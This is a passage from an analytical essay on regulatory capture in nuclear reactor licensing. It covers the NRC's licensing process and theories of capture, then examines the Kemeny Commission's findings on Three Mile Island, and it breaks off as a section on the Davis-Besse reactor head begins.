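# Regulatory Capture in Nuclear Licensing, from Three Mile Island and Fukushima to Frontier AI Review

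## How reactor approval works and what regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns a regulator's decisions against the public interest. Two of the best-known accusations of capture concern nuclear power. Official inquiries after the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011) both found that the bodies approving reactors had favoured the industry over public safety. It is harder to establish whether capture explains those failures or later ones. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, where public and private reviewers test leading developers' models and judge their safety documents.

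The United States and Japan both have an approval regime for reactors, meaning a company may not build or operate one until a public body has accepted its safety evidence.

### From application to licence

In the United States that body is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nearly all of today's operating plants were licensed in two steps, first with a construction permit and then with an operating licence. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* outlines this procedure.

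The company starts by writing a Safety Analysis Report, which describes the reactor and the site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and explains which features of the plant would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check that the application contains enough to review, then assess it against the regulations. Their review covers the geology and population around the site, the plant's predicted response to accidents, the company's technical qualifications, radioactive discharges, and emergency plans. They publish their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. A separate panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application and advises the commissioners. Before the NRC can issue a construction permit, a board of one lawyer and two technical experts must hold a public hearing, and members of the public can petition to take part as full parties.

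To get an operating licence, the company submits a final version of its safety report, and the staff and the advisory committee review it again. This time a hearing takes place only if someone with an interest at stake asks for one. Once the plant is running, the NRC oversees it for the rest of its life.

The company must show that the plant can withstand a set of accidents and natural hazards called the design basis. If the design basis includes an earthquake of a certain strength, the company must show that the cooling pumps would survive it, but not that they would survive a stronger one. A plant that meets every requirement can therefore still be dangerous if an event outside the design basis occurs. The company also drafts the design basis. An application for approval of a standard design presents it along with an analysis of how the plant copes with it.

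Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor, instead of going through the two steps. They can cite a standard design that the NRC has already certified. A certification lasts 15 years and isn't tied to any site. Under a combined licence the company performs the inspections and tests that show it built the plant as promised, and the NRC verifies that it did so before allowing operation. The aim was to make licensing more predictable. Questions the NRC settled at certification stay closed when a company later applies to build. The NRC can change a certified design only if the design breaks the rules that applied at certification or if adequate protection of the public requires the change. An error that the staff accept at certification can therefore reach every plant that uses the design.

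The NRC's rules are changing quickly. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, counted more than 20 draft rules, plus a new licensing route that the NRC finalised in March 2026. In September, the NRC proposed a broad revision of licensing and oversight for existing plants and new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Why the company supplies the evidence

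When the NRC reviews a standard design, it relies "primarily on the information submitted by the applicant", according to its backgrounder. There are ordinary reasons for this. The company designed the reactor, holds the test data and employs the people who understand both. A regulator would need something like a second design team, at public expense, to produce its own safety case. Putting the burden of proof on the applicant also means that a gap in the evidence should count against the company.

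NRC staff can run their own calculations, called confirmatory analyses. Under staff guidance, though, a branch chief should approve the need for one, including why the staff could not rely on the application or why their own analysis would be more effective. Relying on the application is therefore the default. This is a sensible way to ration expert time, but it works less well when nothing in the application arouses suspicion, because the staff need a doubt to justify a check.

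A recent NRC rule also lets applicants demonstrate safety by drawing on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. A public body has then approved the evidence, but the NRC has still not tested it itself.

Information dependence is a regulator's reliance on evidence that the regulated company produces, selects or interprets. Approval regimes have it by design, so it does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

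### The separation of 1974

For two decades, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors while also developing and promoting nuclear technology. In June 1974, the Senate Committee on Government Operations reported on a bill to split the agency, which it explained as a response to "growing criticism that there is a basic conflict" between the two roles.

That October the bill became law as the U.S. Congress's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. Congress abolished the AEC, gave its development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (later part of the Department of Energy), and gave licensing to the NRC. The new regulator got five commissioners with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The President could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. (The Supreme Court has since affirmed a wider presidential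 power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, as Geiger notes.)

Under the original bill, the regulator would still have had to use the development agency's staff or outside contractors for its safety research. The Senate committee thought this left the two agencies incompletely separated. It wanted the regulator to have its own research staff, and expected most of the AEC's 54 reactor safety research personnel to transfer. But these people managed research that contractors carried out, mostly in AEC facilities. The final Act also described the purpose of the transferred research staff as "confirmatory assessment" relating to licensing and other regulation. Even the legislators most worried about independent evidence were equipping the NRC to check a company's safety case, which is a much smaller job than building one.

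Congress transferred the AEC's licensing staff to the NRC along with their functions, and four of the first five NRC commissioners had AEC experience. The Act ended a formal conflict of duties but did less to change how regulators thought, and the company applying for a license remained the main source of evidence.

### What counts as capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler developed the best-known theory of how industries come to control their regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

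Stigler expected industries to want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railroads over short distances, so railroads had the most to gain from strict limits where rail hauls were short. Stigler found that limits were looser in states with longer average rail hauls, and also in states with more farm trucks and better roads. Texas and Louisiana limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so could not compete with the train.

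This picture fits reactor safety poorly. A utility with a working reactor may not mind rules that keep competitors out, but it cares more about avoiding an expensive modification or a long shutdown. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call the version that matters here "corrosive capture", in which firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still benefits from regulation but less than it should, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new policy and agency.

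Their larger complaint is that Stigler's standard of proof is too weak. He held that one should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. But nearly every regulation makes someone better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some and can then claim that they captured the regulator. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his own chapter of the book, Carpenter adds that a regulator's decisions may match an industry's wishes for innocent reasons. For example, the industry and the public sometimes want the same thing.

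Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation moving, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry not only had a motive but acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

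*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this line of work and defines capture more briefly as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. This definition excludes policy failures in which companies played no part and lobbying that leaves the public no worse off.

The definitions differ on whether capture requires intent. Carpenter and Moss say it does. They concede that this requirement may miss real cases, but accept that because they think false accusations are far more common. The looser test looks more usable for reactor regulators, because companies seldom write down that they mean to weaken safety, and many of their engineers would sincerely deny it. An inquiry can often establish what a company asked for, through which channel, and what the regulator did next. On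 that basis, regulatory capture is industry influence that turns a regulator's decisions against the public interest through an identifiable mechanism. Because this definition does not require intent, it relies more on the mechanism, which must be more specific than "they were too close."

"Public interest" is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works reasonably well for reactors, where the NRC's legal task is to protect public health and safety, but less well where no settled statute exists, as with AI. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, 17 interviews produced 14 different goals.

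### How influence reaches a regulator

Material inducements are the familiar mechanism of capture. They include gifts, the prospect of a well-paid job with the company later, and threats. Carpenter and Moss treat threats separately from bribes, because a threatened regulator may want to serve the public but still back down for fear of a lawsuit or the company's political friends.

Information dependence can lead to capture even when the official has nothing to gain or fear. A company can choose which studies to submit, frame the question to leave out an awkward hazard, or submit more documents than the reviewers can read. Because the dependence itself is normal, the warning sign is a company exploiting it, for instance by resisting a request for raw data or lobbying against the regulator's research budget.

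Cultural capture occurs when regulators adopt an industry's beliefs and priorities without being bribed, threatened or promised jobs. Wei and colleagues list shared group identity, personal networks and deference to status as the channels. As early as 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to get the new Interstate Commerce Commission abolished, because such a body would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission.

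Cultural capture is also the hardest form to prove. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shift in regulators' thinking counts only if firms set out to produce it for their own benefit. Wei and colleagues would also count companies that take advantage of existing social ties. Even this broader definition requires some traceable influence. Regulators and industry engineers who trained at the same universities will agree about many things without such influence, sometimes because those things are true.

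### One decision, several explanations

Suppose a company wants to run a reactor beside a river. Its safety report puts the highest credible flood at five metres, and the emergency generators stand at six. The regulator's staff accept the figure and the plant gets its licence. Twelve years later the river reaches seven metres and floods the generators.

Those facts are compatible with any form of capture. They are equally compatible with incompetence, an honest error that the regulator shared with the industry, deception by the company, and political direction, in which elected leaders or a ministry control the regulator's decision.

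| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material inducement | The official who approved the figure was discussing a job with the company | Dates of the job talks; stricter treatment of other companies by the same official |
| Information dependence, exploited | The company picked the flood records and lobbied successfully against an independent study | Minutes showing that staff wanted the study, and why they gave it up |
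| Cultural capture | Staff knew of geological traces of larger floods and dismissed them, as the company's engineers had taught them to | Memos repeating the company's reasoning without checking it; outside experts who took the traces seriously |
| Incompetence | Staff misread the records, or had nobody who understood river floods | Similar mistakes in cases where the industry had nothing to gain, including some that cost it money |
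| Shared honest error | No expert at the time had reason to expect more than five metres | The scientific literature of the day; figures that foreign regulators accepted for similar rivers |
| Deception | The company's consultants calculated seven metres and it withheld the result | The company's internal files, compared with its application |
| Political direction | A minister ordered approval before a winter power shortage | The order itself, and any record of who asked for it |

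More than one row can apply at once. A lazy reviewer is easier to deceive, and a minister in a hurry may be repeating what a company said. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected institutions is less likely to be capture, because voters have some say in it. But if the minister gave the order at the company's request, the company still influenced the regulator through the minister. Wei and colleagues count pressure on legislatures and White House offices as a direct mechanism of capture. If the minister was worried about blackouts and the company had no part in the order, it was not capture, though it may still have been a terrible decision.

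Cultural capture and shared honest error are the hardest explanations for an inquiry to tell apart, because in both the regulator sincerely believes what the company believes. The best way to distinguish them is to look at contrary evidence. If geologists had already published signs of larger floods, an inquiry can check whether the staff judged those signs on their merits or adopted the company's reasons for ignoring them. If there was no contrary evidence, honest error explains most of the mistake.

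### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to each of the real cases:

1. Did the decision harm the public interest?
2. Did industry influence cause the decision?
3. Would a regulator free of that influence have decided otherwise?

A regulator that accepts too low a flood level when approving a reactor harms people by exposing them to a danger the law was meant to prevent, even if no flood occurs. An accident does not by itself prove that the regulator made a bad decision, because no regulator can exclude every risk.

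To establish capture, an inquiry must show that industry influence caused the regulator's decision. A decision caused by incompetence does not qualify, nor does one caused by political direction, unless the industry was behind that direction. A retired official's job with a utility shows an opportunity for influence, but the inquiry still needs evidence connecting the job to the decision.

The last question is a counterfactual, and the fairer way to answer it is to imagine an independent regulator with the same file and the same legal powers, and ask whether it would have accepted the file as it stood. If we instead imagined a regulator that knew what the company had hidden, such as a seven-metre flood estimate, every successful lie would count as capture, because that regulator would certainly have decided differently. If the independent regulator would also have been fooled by the file,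 the explanation is deception. But if it would have asked for the consultants' calculations, and the actual regulator did not because of industry influence, then capture is part of the explanation even though the company lied.

Inquiries cannot rerun the decision, but they can instead look at what other countries' regulators required for the same hazard, how the same agency handled problems that would have cost the industry nothing to fix, and what its own dissenting staff wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

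## The US regulator before Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission's findings

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of Three Mile Island's second reactor (TMI-2), near Middletown, Pennsylvania, opened to release excess pressure and then failed to close. Water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators didn't realise, because the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they thought the system was overfilling. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The pumps would have prevented this damage at full flow. Most of the radioactivity stayed inside the plant. The highest estimated dose to a member of the public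 was 70 millirems, less than people in the area receive from natural sources in a year.

Two weeks later President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its 12 members included a state governor, a professor of nuclear engineering, the president of the steelworkers' union, the president of a conservation society and a resident of Middletown. They had six months, and with their staff they took more than 150 formal depositions, heard sworn testimony at public hearings, and collected enough documents to fill about 300 feet of shelving. Each recommendation needed votes from a majority of the members.

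This gave them better evidence about how a regulator works internally than most outsiders get. But they studied one accident at one plant, not the industry as a whole. They also knew the outcome, which can make a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

The Kemeny Commission's main conclusion was that preventing another accident as serious as Three Mile Island would require fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes. Congress had voted five years earlier to separate licensing from the promotional work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but the Kemeny Commission saw evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience". Whether these errors amount to regulatory capture depends on their causes, which differ considerably from one finding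 to the next.

### What an applicant could leave out

Applicants had to analyse accidents in which a single component failed, but not those in which two systems failed independently, as happened at TMI-2. NRC reviewers concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Such a break leaves no time for human action, so the equipment has to respond automatically. When an accident develops slowly, as with a small leak, the outcome may depend on what the operators do.

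Like the analysis, operator training did not cover two independent failures. Before the accident, the simulator could not reproduce the conditions operators faced that morning.

The Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC commissioned and which appeared in 1974, showed that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could end just as badly. Even so, the NRC made no systematic use of the study in its design reviews. Working from the study, the Kemeny Commission concluded that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island should have come as no surprise, because US plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years in total.

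This finding supports a charge of capture on two of the three questions set out earlier. The narrow analysis exposed the public to a danger that the licensing process existed to prevent. An independent regulator with the same file would also have had the study, and so a reason to ask about small leaks. The third question is what part the industry played in the decision. Companies had a motive, because analysing fewer accidents saved them money, but the Commission did not describe any company or trade association persuading the NRC to set the study aside.

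Witnesses repeatedly used the word "mindset". Roger Mattson, the director of the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, used it five times in ten minutes at one hearing. By his account, people had assumed that the operator was "a force for good", so leaving operators out of the calculations seemed cautious. Regulators and industry engineers both believed this. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reached a compatible conclusion in *Three Mile Island* (1980), a comparison of eight investigations of the accident. The NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time, but most of them had not seemed important under its approach to licensing and design.

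It seems most accurate to say that people who sincerely thought the plants were safe neglected contrary evidence the regulator already had. Because the regulator had that evidence, this isn't quite the "shared honest error" of the flooded reactor in the earlier example.

Something similar happened with hydrogen, which forms when very hot fuel cladding reacts with steam. During licensing, the company told the NRC that hydrogen would not build up significantly inside the containment building until weeks after a large pipe break, and the NRC agreed. The small leak at TMI-2 produced enough hydrogen in ten hours to burn and raise the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch. The company's statement may have been correct about large breaks, but the company and the NRC had been discussing a different kind of accident from the one that happened.

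The NRC put most of its effort into equipment labelled "safety-related". Equipment without the label could be left out of the licensing review, did not have to meet the NRC's design criteria or have a backup, and ordinarily got no NRC inspection. There were no precise criteria for applying the label, and the company proposed which items should carry it, subject to the NRC's approval. According to the Kemeny Commission, the relief valve at TMI-2 had no label because the block valve behind it could shut off a leak, and the block valve had no label because the relief valve was in front of it.

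Here the NRC did depend on the company to make the first classification, but it is hard to see how the company exploited this. Each exemption looks reasonable by itself, and only someone who read the two together would see the mistake. Poor organisation is enough to explain why the NRC missed it. No identifiable office there was responsible for examining a plant's overall design, including the interactions between its major systems. With such an office, even a regulator fairly friendly to the industry would probably have noticed the mistake.

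### A safety problem nobody had to solve

In 1976, while the NRC was reviewing TMI-2 for its operating licence, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended further analysis of various possible accidents, including improbable ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The NRC's staff designated the request a "generic issue", their label for a safety problem common to several plants. Under NRC practice, the staff could finish licensing a plant without resolving a generic issue. TMI-2 got its licence two years later with this one still unresolved.

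There is a decent argument for labelling a safety issue "generic". If 50 reactors share a problem, it makes little sense for 50 licence applicants to solve it separately. The Kemeny Commission would have accepted this arrangement if the NRC had had a strict procedure for resolving generic issues on time. The NRC had no such procedure, and some issues stayed open for many years, including the question of what would happen if a reactor failed to shut down automatically during a disturbance.

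The 1976 request is some of the best evidence in the inquiry on the counterfactual question. An expert body reviewing the same application asked for more analysis before the accident, which partly answers the worry about hindsight and shows that the staff could have asked for more too. Nobody can say whether the extra analysis would have covered a stuck relief valve.

The only explanation the Commission suggested was that the label "may provide a convenient way of postponing decision on a difficult question". Postponement suited both the company, which got its licence sooner, and the staff, who had other applications waiting. The Commission did not report that the company had asked for the label, so overwork among the staff explains the evidence about as well as industry influence does.

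Generic issues still drew criticism long after the accident. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) that the NRC had acquiesced to the industry for nearly twenty years by letting significant safety problems fester. Slow resolution of safety problems is consistent with that charge, but an agency that was merely inefficient would likely be slow too.

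TMI-2's position after licensing points towards the second explanation. The NRC often licensed plants with safety items still open. If many were open, the division that supervised operating reactors could refuse to take over the plant from the division that had managed its licensing. When the accident happened, 13 months after TMI-2 began running on its licence, the plant was still between the two divisions, and neither was giving it enough attention.

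### Money already spent, and the trade association's objection

A company did not need complete design plans to get a construction permit. The full safety review therefore came at the second step, the operating licence, after the company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The Kemeny Commission thought this timing could make reviewers reluctant to order major changes.

That is plausible, and it would not require any lobbying, because a reviewer who finds a serious flaw in a nearly finished plant knows how much it will cost to fix. But the Commission raised this only as a possibility and gave no example of a change that the staff had wanted at TMI-2 and given up. An independent regulator working under the same two-step rules would have faced the same half-built plant, so the fault lies mostly in the order of the steps.

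The strongest evidence of industry influence concerns control-room instruments. As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose and control an accident. Opposition from the industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, delayed the requirement. One of its arguments was that the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, which were more severe than anything in the design basis, and that companies should not have to measure accidents they did not have to design for.

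On 28 March the TMI-2 control room could not display the full range of temperatures from the sensors in the core. The Commission found that this contributed to the confusion when the operators tried to lower the pressure rapidly.

This is the only licensing finding that includes a harm, a named organisation, a recorded objection and a delay that the Commission attributed to the objection. The case that the delay would not have happened without the objection is also reasonably strong, because the NRC had been considering the instruments on its own initiative before the industry objected. However, I would not call the Forum's argument frivolous.

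Operators most needed those readings in an accident worse than the designers had planned for, and the Forum's argument ruled out that use. Still, a rule that reaches beyond the design basis has no obvious stopping point, and a company could fairly ask what other requirements would follow.

This delay probably counts as capture under the definition used here, which does not require intent. Carpenter and Moss would need more evidence, because they look for consistent or repeated movement towards the industry's interest, and this delay involved only one requirement. It is also unclear how much the delay mattered at TMI-2, because even if the NRC had adopted the requirement promptly, it might not have applied it to a plant already under construction.

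The NRC's record on "backfitting", or applying new safety requirements to plants already licensed or permitted, gives some reason for that doubt. When the NRC issued new safety guidelines, it usually did not review systematically, plant by plant, whether older plants should meet them. In 1975 it adopted a Standard Review Plan, a set of criteria for judging applications, but decided not to apply it to plants, including TMI-2, that had received construction permits before September of that year. Mattson told the inquiry that if the NRC had gone through the plan item by item, it would probably have required plants like TMI-2 to seal their containment buildings in response to more than one kind of signal. TMI-2's building sealed only when the pressure inside exceeded 4 pounds per square inch, which took several hours. The delay had little effect on how much radioactivity escaped.

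The NRC made a similar decision about emergency planning. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told Congress that it had not imposed stricter requirements on operating plants because it had to balance costs against safety. The congressional committee looked into this and found no significant cost burden. A regulator may legitimately weigh costs, but the NRC seems to have relied on an unchecked assumption about them, one that favoured the companies. This looks a little like cultural capture, but to establish that, one would need to know where Hendrie and the staff got the idea that the requirements were expensive, which the Kemeny Commission did not trace.

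### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both this reactor and the one at TMI-2. The pressure fell while the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve. The operators relied on the rising level and interfered with the emergency pumps. Nothing serious followed, because the plant was running at 9% of full power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

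Several people recognised this danger before the accident. In January 1978 an NRC official warned that operators would probably make the same mistake in an accident of this type. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the advisory committee. About 13 months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that it was quite possible, perhaps even probable, that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. According to the Kemeny Commission, no new instructions resulted, and neither the supplier nor the NRC told other utilities what their operators should do.

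An NRC inspector also raised concerns about the operators' handling of the pumps. He took them to the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement during 1978 but made no progress for about five months. He then used the NRC's "open-door policy" to go directly to two of the five commissioners, who thought the complaint serious enough to look into. They met him one week before the accident at TMI-2.

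The low cost of acting on the warning suggests that the regulator failed to pass on information, rather than that it was protecting the industry. Utilities would have needed a letter telling operators to leave the emergency pumps running, plus some training. They would not have had to shut down a reactor or buy equipment. The regulator held the warning for over a year, and its silence hurt the industry as well as the public. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant, and more if they couldn't.

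Commercial incentives may partly explain why the supplier did not act on the memo, though the Commission did not show that they did. It found that suppliers and utilities often had strong financial reasons not to evaluate and report safety problems, since a report could lead to stricter rules and it was unclear which company would pay. In any case, the NRC did not need the memo, because it had investigated Davis-Besse and had heard from one of its officials, one of its inspectors and the Tennessee Valley engineer.

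The NRC published an account of Davis-Besse, but it filed the incident under "valve malfunction" and left out that the operators had interrupted the pumps. This fits the general preoccupation with equipment. A reader at another plant would have learned that a valve had stuck, but not what to do if it happened there.

### Inspecting the paperwork

The NRC's principal inspector for TMI-2 completed an inspection shortly before the accident. He examined the company's records and interviewed its staff, but did not physically examine any equipment.

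His method was common. In 1978 the GAO found that NRC inspectors did little independent testing of construction work, spent little time watching it, relied heavily on the utility's self-evaluation and did not routinely talk to the people who did the work. The Kemeny Commission found similar problems with inspections of operating plants.

Relying on the company is easier to defend during licensing, when only the designer may have the test data, than after the plant is built, when an inspector can check a valve in person. NRC inspectors often did not make such checks, and their instructions seem to have been a large part of the reason. In a survey the NRC commissioned in 1978, most inspectors considered their procedures unclear and said they did not give enough technical guidance. The manual was so long that many did not understand precisely what they were supposed to do.

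Companies also had to send the NRC reports on important incidents, known as Licensee Event Reports. This was a second way the NRC depended on the companies, since the company that had the incident also evaluated it. The inspection office had no formal system for reviewing the reports and relied on individuals to remember earlier events and spot a pattern. In 1978 the GAO criticised the NRC for failing to search its operating data for common safety problems, and the NRC had still not corrected this when the accident happened.

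The NRC's treatment of fines looks more like favour to the industry. Early in 1979 the GAO reported cases in which the NRC had counted a continuing violation as a single one, taken too long to impose penalties, or reduced them to spare the company financial hardship. In these cases the NRC put the interests of companies it regulated ahead of enforcement. The Kemeny Commission did not establish whether the companies had pressed for leniency or officials had offered it unprompted.

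### Promotional philosophy or bad management

The NRC's inspection office published an investigation in August 1979, two months before the Kemeny report. The office concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of cooling water. This was the nearest thing to a defence of the regulator, because it attributed the failure to the operators.

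The Kemeny Commission gave good reasons why the operators did not follow the procedures for a loss of cooling water. For more than two hours they did not know they were losing water, so they did not think the procedures applied, and the procedures were inconsistent and misleading anyway. The NRC's instructions after the accident were not much clearer. On 5 April it told operators of similar reactors to keep at least two of the main coolant pumps running once the emergency pumps started. On 26 July it told them to shut the coolant pumps down. In August its investigators listed the TMI-2 operators' failure to shut theirs down sooner as a potential violation.

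The NRC also paid for an outside inquiry because it recognised that its staff would have a conflict of interest in investigating themselves. In June 1979 it hired Rogovin, Stern & Huge, a Washington law firm with no previous involvement in nuclear energy, and promised it full independence. Mitchell Rogovin directed the work, with George Frampton as his deputy. The NRC wanted to understand the technical side of the accident and how its own regulatory processes had functioned, and one part of Rogovin and Frampton's *Three Mile Island* covers licensing and regulation before the accident. Their main conclusion was that the problems lay in the management of complex systems, not in the technology.

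Much of the Kemeny report supports that diagnosis. The NRC's five commissioners were unclear about their own role. They had delegated most licensing decisions and, to stay impartial as judges, had adopted rules against discussing licensing cases with key staff. The Kemeny Commission thought these rules needlessly strict. The major offices worked separately and exchanged little information. People at several levels of the NRC had raised the possibility that a misleading water level would confuse operators, but the matter "fell between the cracks".

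The two inquiries differ over attitudes. The Kemeny Commission thought that bad management was only part of the trouble and that key officials below the commissioners still had the AEC's promotional outlook. It quoted a serving NRC commissioner, who said the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The testimony is valuable because the commissioner had no obvious reason to say this, but it is an opinion about the agency in general and doesn't explain any particular decision.

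Emergency planning offers stronger evidence that a commitment to promoting nuclear power influenced regulation. The NRC required companies to plan for evacuation and other protection only within a "low population zone" around each plant, whose size the company calculated from a hypothetical accident. At TMI-2 the radius was 2 miles. During the accident, NRC officials considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away, and none of the local communities within 5 miles had an emergency plan. The Kemeny Commission found evidence that the AEC and then the NRC had given such planning a low priority because officials were confident in the safety equipment and wanted to avoid raising public concern about nuclear power.

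The regulator's confidence in the equipment could have been an honest mistake. Its wish not to alarm the public about nuclear power is harder to excuse, because its job was to protect people from reactors regardless of public opinion. But that wish need not have come from the industry. The licensing staff whom the NRC inherited from the AEC could have brought it with them from a government programme. Cultural capture is a doubtful label here because the government had held these beliefs from the start.

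If the NRC was captured rather than just badly run, its mistakes should mostly have favoured the industry. The Kemeny report describes many that hurt the industry or at least did not help it, including the NRC's handling of the Davis-Besse warning. The regulations had become so voluminous that companies spent immense effort on compliance, which they then mistook for safety. During the accident, some NRC officials misread a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation. Others spread the mistaken fear that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor was about to explode, which did the industry no good.

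On the other hand, the reduced fines, the delayed instruments, the older plants left alone and the licences granted with safety questions open all saved companies money or time. Management failure explains more of the individual findings, including the ones closest to the accident, but it does not explain why so many of the decisions about cost and delay favoured the companies. Explaining that requires something like the promotional outlook and, in the case of the instruments, direct opposition from the trade association.

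The Kemeny Commission did not use the word "capture" in its overview or in its 12 findings on the NRC. This may be only a difference in vocabulary, since its phrase "erred on the side of the industry's convenience" describes something similar. But the Commission accused the NRC of having the wrong attitudes and priorities, and mostly did not ask who had produced them.

### A single administrator, and Nader's complaint

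The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, who would run an independent agency within the executive branch. The administrator would come from outside the NRC and be free to reorganise the agency and bring in "new blood". A separate committee would monitor the agency's performance, and the federal health department would have to review radiation-related health issues. The Commission also recommended that companies meet higher standards of organisation and management before they could get a licence.

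The members voted unanimously that, in the meantime, the NRC should not issue any new permit or licence until it had considered whether the plant needed the safety improvements the inquiry recommended, reviewed the company's competence and operator training, and approved the state and local emergency plans. The NRC ultimately kept its five commissioners and was reformed in other ways.

In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that the commission's members had written their report "to avoid a clarity of response". He objected mainly that they had not called for a halt to new plants until the fundamental changes were in place. According to Nader, the transcripts showed that a majority generally favoured a moratorium on construction but disagreed about its conditions, and Kemeny had chosen to avoid the matter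 instead of negotiating a compromise. An industry representative summed up the result as "Proceed, but proceed with caution."

This seems unfair as a criticism of the diagnosis. The last of the 12 findings states plainly that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. Nader's criticism of the remedy is stronger. It was odd to let a regulator that could not do its job go on licensing reactors, even under conditions, when it would also decide whether applicants had met them. By Nader's account, Kemeny had a similar worry and dismissed a moratorium because the regulators would simply declare its conditions met and lift it.

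Nader also objected that the Commission had reorganised the agency without making it accountable to the public. He wanted funding for citizens who intervene in licensing cases, protection for whistleblowers, and consumer advocacy, and he found none of these in the proposals. Their absence matters for capture because a single administrator can fix an agency whose offices don't share information, but may listen to a trade association as readily as five commissioners did. Citizens with money for their own experts could have contested the Atomic Industrial Forum's objection to the instruments, and the inspector who spent five months trying to be heard might have succeeded sooner with an outside body to go to.

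In *TMI Lessons*, written much later, Devanney regards the Kemeny and Rogovin reports as factual but as products of the establishment that "tread very lightly" on accountability. The Kemeny Commission did, however, strongly criticize the NRC as an institution. Devanney's criticism applies better to decisions the Commission described without establishing who had pressed for them, such as reducing the fines and labeling the advisory committee's request "generic".

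## The reformed US regulator and the Davis-Besse reactor head, 2001–2002

President Carter kept the NRC's five commissioners instead of replacing them with the single administrator the Kemeny Commission wanted, but gave their chair more power. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) set out the chair's duties as principal executive officer. Carter's *Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* required the chair to delegate hiring and daily administration to an executive director. GAO supported this arrangement in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* because it thought a commission was better at settling policy and a strong chair would make daily operations more efficient. Some commissioners worried about keeping access to information and holding the chair accountable.

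The Kemeny Commission had also wanted leadership from outside the agency. Carter cited that recommendation in his letter to Joseph Hendrie, whom he removed as chairman in December 1979. But the interim replacement, John Ahearne, was already a commissioner, and in March 1981 President Reagan made Hendrie chairman again. According to Geiger, people saw Hendrie's return as a reaction to the slow pace of licensing under Ahearne.

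Other reforms changed the NRC's daily work more. It set up an office to analyse operating experience from all plants, which GAO had recommended in 1978, before the accident. It also added resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant, until every operating plant had at least one.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It sets standards for running a plant and sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to judge each plant against them. Its members have a selfish reason to take this seriously, since an accident at one company's reactor damages the whole industry. However, the institute does not publish its evaluations and cannot order a plant to shut down.

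### Cracked nozzles and a year-end deadline

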